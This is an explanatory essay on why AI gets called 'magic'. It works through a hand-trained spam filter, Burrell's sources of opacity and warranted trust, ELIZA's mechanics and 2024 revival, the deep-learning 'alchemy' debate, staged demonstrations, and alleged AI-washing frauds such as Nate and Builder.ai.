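# Distrust of AI as "magic": reproducible code, inspection and what counts as understanding a model

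## What a learned model is, and what it means to trust one

Distrust of AI as "magic" is the suspicion that a computer system relies on a trick if it performs well but nobody can explain how. People who suspect this often ask to see the code or ask whether anyone understands the system. For most older software, programmers could address both by showing the code, because they had written the rules the program followed and could point to the line behind a given decision.

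Most current AI systems are learned models. Numbers fitted to data determine most of what they do, and rules written by people determine much less. In *Enchanted Determinism*, a study of how experts and the public talk about these systems, Campolo and Crawford (2020) give the example of face recognition. Researchers give the program a large collection of photographs without defining an eye or a nose, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's numbers until it can tell faces apart. The patterns it uses may mean nothing to a person, and some are accidental, such as similar backgrounds in the photographs.

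### A spam filter with three numbers

A spam filter can be small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that it uses two features of each email: x1, the number of times the word "free" occurs, and x2, the number of links. The filter computes

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

and files the message as spam if the score is above zero, and in the inbox otherwise. The formula and the filing rule are source code, meaning instructions that a human wrote. The numbers w1, w2 and b are the weights, also called parameters, and the programmer leaves them blank.

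Training sets the three weights, w1, w2 and b. For example, suppose an office worker has sorted two messages. The one marked as spam contains "free" three times and has one link. The one the worker wanted has two links and no "free". All three weights start at zero. A very simple training procedure goes through the messages in turn and changes nothing when the filter is right. When the filter lets spam through, the procedure adds the message's features to w1 and w2, and 1 to b. When the filter blocks a wanted message, the procedure subtracts these amounts instead.

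The first message scores 0 and wrongly lands in the inbox, so the weights become w1 = 3, w2 = 1 and b = 1. The second message now scores 3×0 + 1×2 + 1 = 3 and wrongly lands in the spam folder. Subtracting its features leaves w1 = 3, w2 = −1 and b = 0. The two messages now score 8 and −2, both on the correct side of zero, so training stops.

Suppose someone who organises free concerts sorts the same two messages the opposite way. The same procedure, starting again from zero, gives w1 = −3, w2 = 1 and b = 0. Both people then receive a new message that contains "free" twice and one link.

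| Whose filter | w1 | w2 | b | Score of the new message | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3×2 − 1×1 + 0 = 5 | Spam |
| Concert organiser | −3 | 1 | 0 | −3×2 + 1×1 + 0 = −5 | Inbox |

The two filters make opposite decisions even though their source code is identical. Someone who had read all of the code but seen nothing else could not say where the new message would go. Applying finished weights to a new message is called running the model, and here it does not change the weights.

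### From three weights to trillions

A neural network, the kind of learned model behind today's chatbots, consists of many weighted sums like this one, arranged in layers. Each layer computes new sums from the previous layer's output, applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results on. Training changes the weights more gradually than in the spam filter. The procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error on the current examples, then moves each weight a little that way. For a language model, the error measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of a text.

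The code for all this can be short. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presented 200 lines of plain Python that train and run a small network resembling GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and described everything beyond those lines as "just efficiency". The programmer rezhajul notes in *microgpt demystifying llms*, a commentary on the script, that the resulting model has 4,192 weights. Commercial models share its core loop but have hundreds of billions of weights. Other kinds of learned model can also have short code. According to *Divinatory Computation*, an essay on AI and Africa, a robust program for recognising written characters takes fewer than a hundred lines, after which it depends on the weights it has learned.

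Larger models differ from Karpathy's mostly in the engineering and in how many numbers they contain. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the size of its language model for Indian languages as exactly 31,749,975,232 weights. Of these, 2 × 32,000 × 2,688 = 172,032,000 came from adding 32,000 entries to the model's vocabulary, because each entry needed a row of 2,688 numbers in two separate tables.

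Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is far larger again. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A person reading one weight per second, without sleeping, would need nearly 89,000 years to read them all. The design grew much less than the number of weights. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes the preceding model, K3, as essentially a scaled-up version of an earlier Moonshot design with 48 billion weights, plus one new component.

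Large models, like the two spam filters, can share a design and differ in their weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* tells engineers that K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5 and that they can reuse the earlier deployment method. They still have to replace the weights. Further training also changes what a model can do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. On the company's in-house test of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%.

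Large models are tedious to read, and their individual weights are also harder to interpret. In the office worker's filter, w1 = 3 means that each "free" pushes a message towards the spam folder. A weight deep inside a large network multiplies an intermediate number that is already a mixture of many others, and it usually has no comparably plain meaning.

### What "show me the code" can mean

Someone who asks for a learned model's code could mean the code that runs the model, the code that trained it, the weights, or the training data and settings. Developers treat these as separate things to publish. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) calls its language model, which has 16 billion weights, "fully open" and lists the weights, training configurations, data mixtures and training code as distinct parts of the release. Other developers publish only the weights.

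The spam filter's running code alone shows a stranger the form of the calculation. With the weights as well, the stranger can work out the decision on any message, but not why "free" counts against a message in one mailbox and in favour of it in the other. The reason is how two people sorted their mail, which can't be recovered from the numbers 3 and −1. So a company can honestly answer "here is the code" and still settle none of the questioner's doubts.

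### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The same program may therefore be opaque to a customer but transparent to the engineer who wrote it. Jenna Burrell's often-cited article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traces the opacity of machine-learning systems to three sources.

People tend to suspect deliberate secrecy first. A company may hide its system to protect a trade secret or to cover up something discreditable, but it may also have a respectable reason. An email provider that published its spam filter, for example, would help spammers write messages that get past it. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, either to the public or to an inspector bound to keep the details confidential.

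Burrell's second source of opacity is a lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read source code, so publishing it does little for them. Education is the answer, and it can help a lot with a program as small as Karpathy's, which a patient beginner might master line by line.

The third source of opacity is the scale and complexity of the model itself, which remains a problem even when nobody is hiding anything and the reader is an expert. Campolo and Crawford quote Burrell's description of a "mismatch" between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the "demands of human-scale reasoning". A training procedure keeps whatever combination of numbers reduces the error, whether or not a person could follow it. The remedy, so far as there is one, is interpretability research, which tries to help people follow how a model produces its outputs.

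These remedies do not substitute for one another. Publishing 2.8 trillion weights ends the secrecy about them but does not reduce the third kind of opacity. A suspicious questioner may then conclude that the company is still holding something back, when its own engineers lack the explanation too. A company can make the reverse error by pleading that its model is too complex for anyone to understand when the questioner only wanted to know what data went into it, which is a matter of disclosure.

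Inspecting a model, repeating its results and understanding it are different things. Inspecting means having access to a system's code, weights or data and reading them. Repeating means obtaining a reported result again, which researchers do at several levels of strictness. Understanding means following how the model gets from its input to its output, although specialists disagree about how much of that a person must grasp. An engineer who downloads a large model can inspect every weight and repeat a published test score within days, but may understand very little about how the model produces its output.

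### Trust and warranted trust

Most users of a learned model will never look at its weights but must still decide whether to depend on it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust for this situation, starting with risk. A loan officer who relies on an AI system's credit score knows that the score could be wrong and the borrower could then default. Under their definition, trust is not involved when the user has nothing to lose or already knows the answer. They therefore give little weight to experiments that ask volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

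People trust a system to do a particular thing. Jacovi and colleagues call this a contract, and insist that anyone who discusses trust in AI should state it. Someone may trust a spam filter to catch most spam without trusting it never to lose an invoice. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfill that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong.

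A user's belief about a system may not match what the system can do. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether changing the system's actual capability would, at least in theory, change the trust. The paper that gives this definition uses the example of a model with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, that user's trust would stay the same, so it was unwarranted even while the model worked. The paper also cites a study by Ghassemi and colleagues (2018) in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

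One could run the test on the office worker by swapping in the concert organiser's weights overnight. If the worker's trust falls as junk mail fills the inbox and colleagues' messages disappear, that trust depended on how the filter behaved. Jacovi and colleagues propose a similar experiment, which measures trust, alters the model's real trustworthiness, and measures trust again. They concede that methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust are underdeveloped, and their definition relies heavily on the words "in theory", since few users ever see a system deliberately spoiled. The underlying idea has support beyond their paper. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, cites several works for the view that users' trust should match a system's capabilities, so that they neither overtrust nor mistrust it.

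Like trust, distrust can be warranted or unwarranted. It is more than the absence of trust, because a person who distrusts a system believes that it may fail and declines the risk. Distrust is warranted if the system's real incapacity causes it, and it is then useful because it lets people use an imperfect system for the things it does well. Someone who suspects every unexplained program of being a trick has unwarranted distrust, even when the program is a trick, because they would have been just as suspicious of a sound one. This does not make their caution foolish, but it does mean that their suspicion is not evidence about the system in question.

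Warranted trust can arise in two ways, which Jacovi and colleagues illustrate with a doctor. A patient may trust the doctor for citing respectable studies in support of a diagnosis. This is intrinsic trust, which rests on the reasoning. To have intrinsic trust in an AI system, a user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning on the task. A layperson who has no idea how an expert should decide a case therefore gains no intrinsic trust from an explanation, even if the model is simple and the explanation is accurate.

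A patient may instead trust the doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses. This is extrinsic trust, which rests on observed behaviour and doesn't require seeing how the system works. It amounts to trust in the evaluation, so the cases used to test the model have to resemble the cases on which the user will depend on it. The office worker's filter classified both of its training messages correctly, but that is no evidence about a swindler's message with five links and one "free", which scores −2 and goes to the inbox. Evidence for extrinsic trust can come from test sets, from the model's record in use, or from an expert who has examined the system and vouches for it. The expert may be the only source available to someone who can neither read code nor run a test. Jacovi and colleagues note that whether the expert deserves to be believed is then a question of trust between people.

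## Why AI programs are called magic

Even experts sometimes call AI magic. In an interview that Campolo and Crawford quote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "still a kind of magic". He meant that researchers had little theory to explain why it worked so well. People watching AI may use the word out of awe, and surveys have linked that sense of magic to acceptance of AI. Sceptics may mean that AI is a conjuring trick, impressive to watch but with something dull behind it.

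Showing how a program works can settle the sceptics' charge, but it would not have satisfied Russell, who knew how neural networks compute their outputs and wanted to know why training them works.

### ELIZA and "I could have written that"

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how a program held typed conversations in English. Weizenbaum, a programmer at MIT, wanted people who were in awe of the program to dismiss it once they understood how it worked. The program's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats patients' remarks back to them.

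ELIZA looks for keywords in what a user types. In "It seems that you hate me", it finds the keyword "you". One template stored with that keyword is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The template splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A companion rule, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, inserts the third part into a stock phrase, and ELIZA replies "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat "It seems that you blorf me" the same way, because no step depends on what the third part means.

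When a message contains no keyword, ELIZA prints an all-purpose remark or brings back something from earlier. The conversation in Weizenbaum's paper ends with an example. A woman has been typing about her father, and when ELIZA prompts her for what else comes to mind when she thinks of him, she types "Bullies". ELIZA then prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there, which she had mentioned near the start. The question reads like a therapist's insight. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, explains that the source code uses a counter that runs repeatedly from one to four. If the counter is at four when a message has no keyword, the program uses the oldest remark it has stored.

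Weizenbaum attributed ELIZA's appearance of understanding to the person typing. Someone who tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users assumed the same of the program.

Weizenbaum wrote that once somebody explains such a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops calling the program intelligent. Weizenbaum had described the same letdown in a 1962 article about a program for the board game gomoku. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes the article's sardonic measure of an AI programmer's success, which multiplies the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on.

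"I could have written that" implies a test of understanding, which is whether a person could have built the program themselves from steps that each make sense to them. The office worker's spam filter passes this test because a reader can redo its training by hand. A neural-network chatbot passes only in part, because a competent programmer could have written code like Karpathy's but not the weights. In his 1962 article, Weizenbaum also joked that programs so complex that their own author loses track "obviously have the highest IQ's", and he gave learning programs as an example.

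A program is not worthless just because people can understand how it works. A chess program can still beat someone who understands every one of its steps. But ELIZA deserved to be thought less of once it was explained, because none of its steps depended on what a sentence meant.

### Understanding ELIZA without its code

For decades, people could explain ELIZA without having seen Weizenbaum's source code. His paper described the procedure in detail and printed the therapist script, but he never published the program. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a research company near MIT, read the paper and thought, as Shrager quotes him, "I bet I could write something to do that." Cosell's version, in the programming language Lisp, spread among universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed Shrager's BASIC version, which was short enough for hobbyists to type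 in and led to hundreds more. Most people who knew "ELIZA" knew one of these versions. Many believed Weizenbaum had written the original in Lisp, but he had used MAD-SLIP, a now obscure language.

In 2021 Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, found a printout of the original ELIZA code among Weizenbaum's papers. Reading the code showed that this version lacked some features described in 1966, but did not show whether it worked. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got it to run on software that imitates the original computer, after writing several missing functions and correcting a one-character error. The program held a conversation again in December 2024. With a corrected copy of the published script, it reproduced the 1966 dialogue except in two places.

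It also crashed when someone typed "you are 999 today", a fault that the team thinks would have been very hard to find by reading the code. Fifty years of copies had not revealed it either. *Executable Archaeology* (2026), an account of reviving the still older Logic Theorist, explains that checking whether an old program did what its makers reported requires running the original code, because a rewrite in a modern language shows only that the language can express the program's algorithm.

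### Enchanted determinism

ELIZA stopped seeming magical when people learned how it worked. Campolo and Crawford are interested in AI that still seems magical after its method is published. They use the term "enchanted determinism" for descriptions of deep learning as both mysterious and dependable. According to such descriptions, science cannot yet explain the systems, but they detect people's identities, emotions and character with unprecedented accuracy.

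Campolo and Crawford take the word "enchanted" from the sociologist Max Weber, who called the modern world disenchanted because people believe that they can, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists of calculation, but experts cannot fully explain its success, so people again describe it as mysterious. Campolo and Crawford distinguish this kind of talk, which spreads when systems succeed, from marketing that covers up failures.

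Campolo and Crawford take some of their evidence from games. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves left Lee "speechless", and a reporter for *Wired* wrote of "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was performing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond human play. This is a useful correction to talk of genius, but it is equally true of every move AlphaGo made, so it does not explain why this one was good.

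Campolo and Crawford's most serious case is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford predicted sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site whose users had stated their orientation. An existing neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simple statistical model predicted orientation from them. The model was right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women, while human judges were right for 61% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces hold more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive, and suggested that hormones before birth might explain the link. Campolo and Crawford object that a correlation "consistent" with a biological theory is not evidence of a biological mechanism. They add that the study included only white people and treated gender and orientation as binary.

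Campolo and Crawford argue that talk of magic protects the people who build such systems. If a system seems accurate and nobody can explain it, its makers can answer criticism with "how could we have known?", while the people it classifies can't tell what to contest. The quotations show that journalists, players and researchers talk this way. There is much weaker evidence that such talk works as an excuse, since Campolo and Crawford cite no court or regulator that accepted it.

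Some of the same quotations are better read as admissions of ignorance. One technical paper says that understanding of how and why neural networks succeed "is still lacking". Researchers who write this for other experts are pointing out a gap, and readers who believe them have more reason to be careful with the systems. Campolo and Crawford concede that much other knowledge, including scientific knowledge, is hard to put into words.

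Calling a program "magic" can be an honest admission that nobody fully understands it, but it becomes an excuse when it covers choices that people made or checks that they could have run. In the face study, Wang and Kosinski could honestly say that they did not know what all the 4,096 numbers captured. But they knew where the photographs came from and whom they had left out, and they chose to publish despite the danger to people in countries where homosexuality is illegal, arguing that the public needed to know about the risk. Not knowing how the classifier worked does not excuse these decisions. It does not excuse a lack of testing either, because a developer who cannot explain a classifier can still measure its errors on people missing from the training data.

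### The alchemy dispute

In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of alchemy, arguing that early successes hid deeper conceptual problems. Ali Rahimi of Google made a similar charge from within the field in December 2017, while accepting a test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience, as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers had methods that worked but did not know why they worked.

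One of his examples was batch normalisation, a method that rescales the numbers inside a network during training to keep their average and spread steady. According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), it cut one training time from thirty days to fifteen, and eventually to three because it allowed higher learning rates, meaning larger corrections to the weights at each step. Its inventors suggested that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the way a layer's inputs keep changing while earlier layers learn. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes how later papers repeated this speculation as fact, one of them calling it "well-known". Its authors admit that they have also presented speculation as explanation in their own papers.

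Hutson's *Science* report *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy* separates the complaint that AI is magic from AI's trouble with reproducing results. Batch normalisation shows the difference, because laboratories all over the world could use it successfully while the explanation for why it worked remained in doubt.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, found the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that people have nearly always built working artefacts before they had a theory of them, as with telescopes before optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he thought, and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because no theorem guaranteed that training would settle on a solution,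 although in practice it did. He compared keeping to methods with good theory to searching for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

This history is a strong argument against rejecting a method merely because nobody can explain it. It is weaker evidence that an explanation will come, since LeCun's list contains only inventions that were eventually explained. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post on the dispute, also defends searching under the lamp, because someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, may sensibly begin where they can see.

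In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the real problem was teaching. Experts discussed entire models at once, so to newcomers the work "looks like magic". He wanted people with good intuitions to pass them on through small building blocks, such as simple experiments and simple theorems. He was not asking researchers to give up methods that worked. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Ben Recht, who shared the award, explained that by rigour they chiefly meant controlled experiments, as in physics, instead of trying things until a benchmark score improved. They also qualified one of their examples, a striking training failure, because a colleague had traced it to a software bug in which a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero.

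The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. LeCun also wanted better theory and was organising a workshop on it, but he rejected the idea that the lack of such theory discredited the people building the systems.

Researchers have since tested whether batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift, using the kind of small experiment Rahimi wanted. CSPaper, a website about computer-science research, summarises several rival accounts. In one, the method mainly helps the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Another, from Rice University and Meta in 2022, compares it to a way of choosing better starting weights. By 2025 the batch normalisation paper had won a test-of-time award of its own, and the award talk reviewed the research for and against the proposed explanations. The original explanation can no longer be treated as established fact, and it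 is still unclear why the method works.

Theory has also progressed more broadly. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point to simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can work out completely, and to simple laws for how performance changes with scale. Some of this already helps engineers, who can use scaling laws to allocate computing power and can carry certain training settings over from small models to large ones. This weakens an old complaint by François Chollet, then at Google, who called ad hoc changes to learning algorithms "folklore and magic spells" (quoted in Campolo and Crawford).

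Much of Rahimi's complaint still stands, however. Simon and colleagues concede that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They think the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were one or two decades ago. They attribute the difficulty to "complexity" rather than "opacity", because researchers can record every weight and every training step. By "opacity" they mean concealment, whereas Burrell uses the word more broadly and counts complexity as one of its sources.

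### How a demonstration is staged

A presenter can make a program look magical whether or not anyone has a theory of how it works. In *Remaking Intelligence*, Sormani (2022) studied a scene from the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, presents a program that plays the Atari game Breakout. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick. Hassabis tells an Oxford audience that the program has to learn everything for itself. After three hundred games, it plays about as well as any human. Hassabis then describes the "amazing thing", which is that the program has found the "optimal strategy" of digging a tunnel around the side of the wall so that the ball bounces behind it.

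Sormani analysed the scene shot by shot and compared it with three other versions of the performance. One came from *Pilgrim in the Microworld*, David Sudnow's 1983 book about learning to play Breakout. Sudnow describes breaking through to the space behind the wall as the player's immediate goal. The overall goal is to clear every brick, which is much harder because the ball can get stuck in an endless loop when few bricks remain. The film presents a familiar opening move as the climax of the program's learning and never shows whether the program can finish the game.

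Sormani also acted out Hassabis's presentation over Zoom, holding a laptop up to the camera. He had trouble matching his words to the pictures, which made him notice how much the film depends on its editing. It cuts quickly between the speaker, the hall and the game, and saves a close-up for the tunnel. The last comparison was with a museum exhibit that explained the program's progress and then invited visitors to play. Its joystick responded slowly, which was part of why visitors felt clumsy beside the machine.

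The re-enactments are one researcher's exercises, and the slow joystick was the museum's, not DeepMind's. The comparison with Sudnow is the most telling because anyone can check it against the film and the book. Even so, a move that human players already know can be a discovery for a program that had to find it by trial and error. Sormani does not allege fraud, such as hidden people doing work credited to the machine. He criticizes only the video and does not address the evidence in DeepMind's 2015 paper in *Nature*, which a doubtful viewer would need to check next.

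## Why a closed system looks like a possible fraud

Someone who sees only a system's output often cannot tell what produced it. If an investor tests a shopping app by tapping "buy" on a pair of trainers, the same trainers arrive whether a learned model or a call-centre worker filled in the shop's order form.

A good performance by a closed system has several possible explanations besides a working model. Hidden people may be doing the work, or the makers may have stored answers to the questions they expect. The model may have memorised items from a published test that was in its training data. The makers may also have edited the demonstration to show only the successful attempt. To tell these apart from a working model, an observer needs some control over the conditions.

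| Rival explanation | What would separate it from a working model |
|---|---|
| Hidden people | Send thousands of requests at once and time the replies, since people fall behind as the queue grows. Better still, run the system on a computer with no network connection. |
| Stored answers | Take a question that the system answered well and change its details at random. A stored answer will no longer fit. |
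| Memorised test items | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty after training has ended. The score will fall sharply if it depended on memory. |
| An edited demonstration | Let an outsider choose the inputs, watch without cuts and count every attempt, including the failures. |

Some of these tests can rule out hidden typists but can't prove that they exist. Instant answers to thousands of simultaneous requests rule them out, but slow answers could still come from a model. The tests also need different amounts of cooperation. Anyone with an account can put new questions to a public chatbot, but the offline test requires a copy of the system, and someone who has only a video can't run any of the tests.

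### The chess-playing Turk

The best-known machine with a person inside was the Turk, a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in Vienna around 1770. A life-sized figure in Turkish dress sat at a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors to show the audience clockwork. A strong chess player hid inside, moving out of sight on a sliding seat as the doors opened, and followed the game using magnets under the board. The audience could look inside, but only in the order the exhibitor chose. After a fire destroyed the machine in 1854, the son of one of its owners revealed how it had worked, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* recalls.

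In his 1836 essay "Maelzel's Chess-Player", Edgar Allan Poe correctly reasoned that a man was inside the Turk, which Maelzel then owned. His best evidence was that Maelzel's assistant, Schlumberger, was never in sight while the Turk played, and that the chess exhibitions stopped when Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond. This pattern is much more likely if a person was hidden inside than if the Turk ran on clockwork.

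Poe also argued, wrongly, that a true machine would win every game, so the Turk's occasional defeats showed that a human was operating it. Real chess programs lose games, so by this argument they would all be frauds too. To that extent, Poe's distrust was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, even though he was right about the Turk. He was also wrong about where the man hid during play, placing him inside the figure rather than in the cabinet.

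### Nate

Prosecutors allege that a modern company did much the same with a shopping app. Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and promised that its app would use AI to complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, sued him at the same time. Saniger denies the charges, and the account that follows is the government's.

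Nate claimed that its app used AI to automate purchases, but the automation rate at the time was "effectively zero percent", according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. According to the SEC's complaint (2025), an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to step in, and Nate's CEO, Saniger, replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites its target customers used most. In June 2021, the month in which Nate finished raising about $34 million more, an employee messaged Saniger that the rate was "essentially zero".

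The investors did make checks. Before one fund invested, one of its employees bought something through the app, and the purchase went through. But the SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers standing by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers would complete those people's later orders promptly. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports, from the indictment, that Nate opened a second call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog after a deadly storm hit the Philippines in October 2021. Investors probably never noticed the delay because their orders went first.

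If this is right, the test purchases failed to reveal the workers because the company knew who was testing. An order from an unfamiliar address would have joined the ordinary queue. Timing the orders might also have exposed the workers, since Saniger had told one investor that an average order took ten seconds, and the SEC says manual processing took substantially longer.

Asking the staff might not have helped, because most employees could not see how little the AI did. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and falsely justified this by calling the data a "trade secret". A visitor could also have met real data scientists, because Nate had acquired AI technology from another company and hired a team to develop it, but the technology never became able to complete purchases consistently.

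From autumn 2021, Nate did automate a significant share of its orders with simple programs. The SEC objects that these "bots" worked only on sites they had been specifically trained on, whereas Saniger had told investors about neural networks that used websites as people do. He had himself criticized bots in a presentation to investors, saying that they crashed whenever a shop changed its site.

A news article raised doubts about Nate's AI in June 2022, and the company closed the following January. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and a court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). *The First Real Test*, a June 2026 review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as in their early stages, with a status conference in the criminal case set for 5 November. It called the matter the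 first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement. No court had yet decided whether the government's account was true.

### What earlier cases established

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about AI. Most of their cases have ended in settlements, which leave the facts less certain than a verdict would. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 after the SEC found that they had advertised AI they did not have. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

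Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, settled with the SEC in January 2025 on the same basis and paid no penalty. The SEC said that Presto had failed to disclose that its supposedly automated product needed people to complete transactions. In *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault consider the facts similar to those alleged against Nate and the treatment of Saniger much harsher. Their law firm represented Presto, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the record shows the difference in penalties sought. The government also accuses Saniger of actively hiding the workers from investors.

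The SEC accused the former head of Kubient, an advertising company, of making up results for software that supposedly used AI to detect fake views of advertisements. He pleaded guilty in a related criminal case, which prosecutors described as an accounting fraud, and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing in the US, has also brought AI-washing cases. Lawyers' counts of these cases differ, presumably because they define AI washing differently. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen between 2024 and May 2026, the latest against three marketing companies over a supposedly AI-powered "Active Listening" tool. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. Neither count shows what proportion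 of AI companies commit fraud, because nobody has checked a representative sample.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company once valued at $1.5 billion, said that its AI assistant, Natasha, would make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. The company entered insolvency in May 2025. Soon afterwards, dozens of news outlets reported that 700 programmers in India had really been doing the work attributed to Natasha.

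The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, repeated the story and then withdrew it after talking to former Builder.ai engineers. They said that about 15 people had built a working code generator, which planned a task, wrote tests, and used the GPT and Claude language models to write the code. Separately, the company used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries to build customers' apps. According to the newsletter, this workforce was the likely origin of the figure of 700. The *Financial Times* had traced the viral claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record as a reporter.

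The newsletter also tried to work out how the alleged fraud would operate. If 700 people had to write code while posing as a machine, customers would wait 10 to 30 minutes for a reply and become suspicious. A manager could offer bonuses for finishing within three minutes and let the programmers use any tools they liked. But by 2024 the obvious tool was a language model, so the cheapest way to fake an AI programmer was to have a language model write the code. This makes the alleged fraud implausible for 2024, but it doesn't show what the company did before such models could write good code.

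A demonstration video from April 2024 cuts from the request to the finished code. Former engineers told the newsletter that the software had been running for a few minutes in the gap. By their account the generator was real but slow, though a suspicious viewer could easily have taken the delay and the edit as signs that hidden people were writing the code.

Some of the dispute remains open. TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, reported that engineers in Noida and Bangalore coded customers' projects by hand and were told to imitate AI responses. It quoted one who said staff could not mention their location. The founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, denied that Natasha was really people. His legal representative told BusinessCloud (2025) that the company had publicly described a system in which engineers worked alongside automation. Builder.ai's 2021 advertising gives this some support, since in it Natasha refers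 to "my network of geeks".

Both accounts could be partly true. The former engineers' evidence is detailed enough to refute the claim that there was no AI, although they worry about their careers and have a reason to defend the product. Their evidence does not show how much of a typical customer's app the AI wrote, or what every customer was told. ITPro's *'The latest example of FOMO investing'* describes an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report in which employees said the company exaggerated its technology to attract customers and investors.

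Builder.ai's worst problem seems to have been its accounts, though the public had suspected it of faking its AI. The company gave lenders a forecast of $220 million in sales for 2024, but the actual figure was about $50 million, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). US prosecutors then asked for financial statements, accounting policies and a customer list, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025). A former employee told Combs (2025), in *Subpoenas issued before Builder.ai declared insolvency*, that the investigators were interested in inflated sales and "round tripping". In the alleged scheme, Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, billed each other for services that did not exist. VerSe's co-founder called the allegation baseless. No charges from the US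 inquiry had been reported by April 2026, according to Laffaz's *India's ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* (2026).

### A misleading video and a disputed model

A demonstration can mislead people even when the model works. In December 2023 Google released a video of Gemini, its new AI model, in which a person draws a duck and plays hand games while the model appears to watch and chat in real time. Google acknowledged to Bloomberg that its staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. A note with the video said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention the typed prompts.

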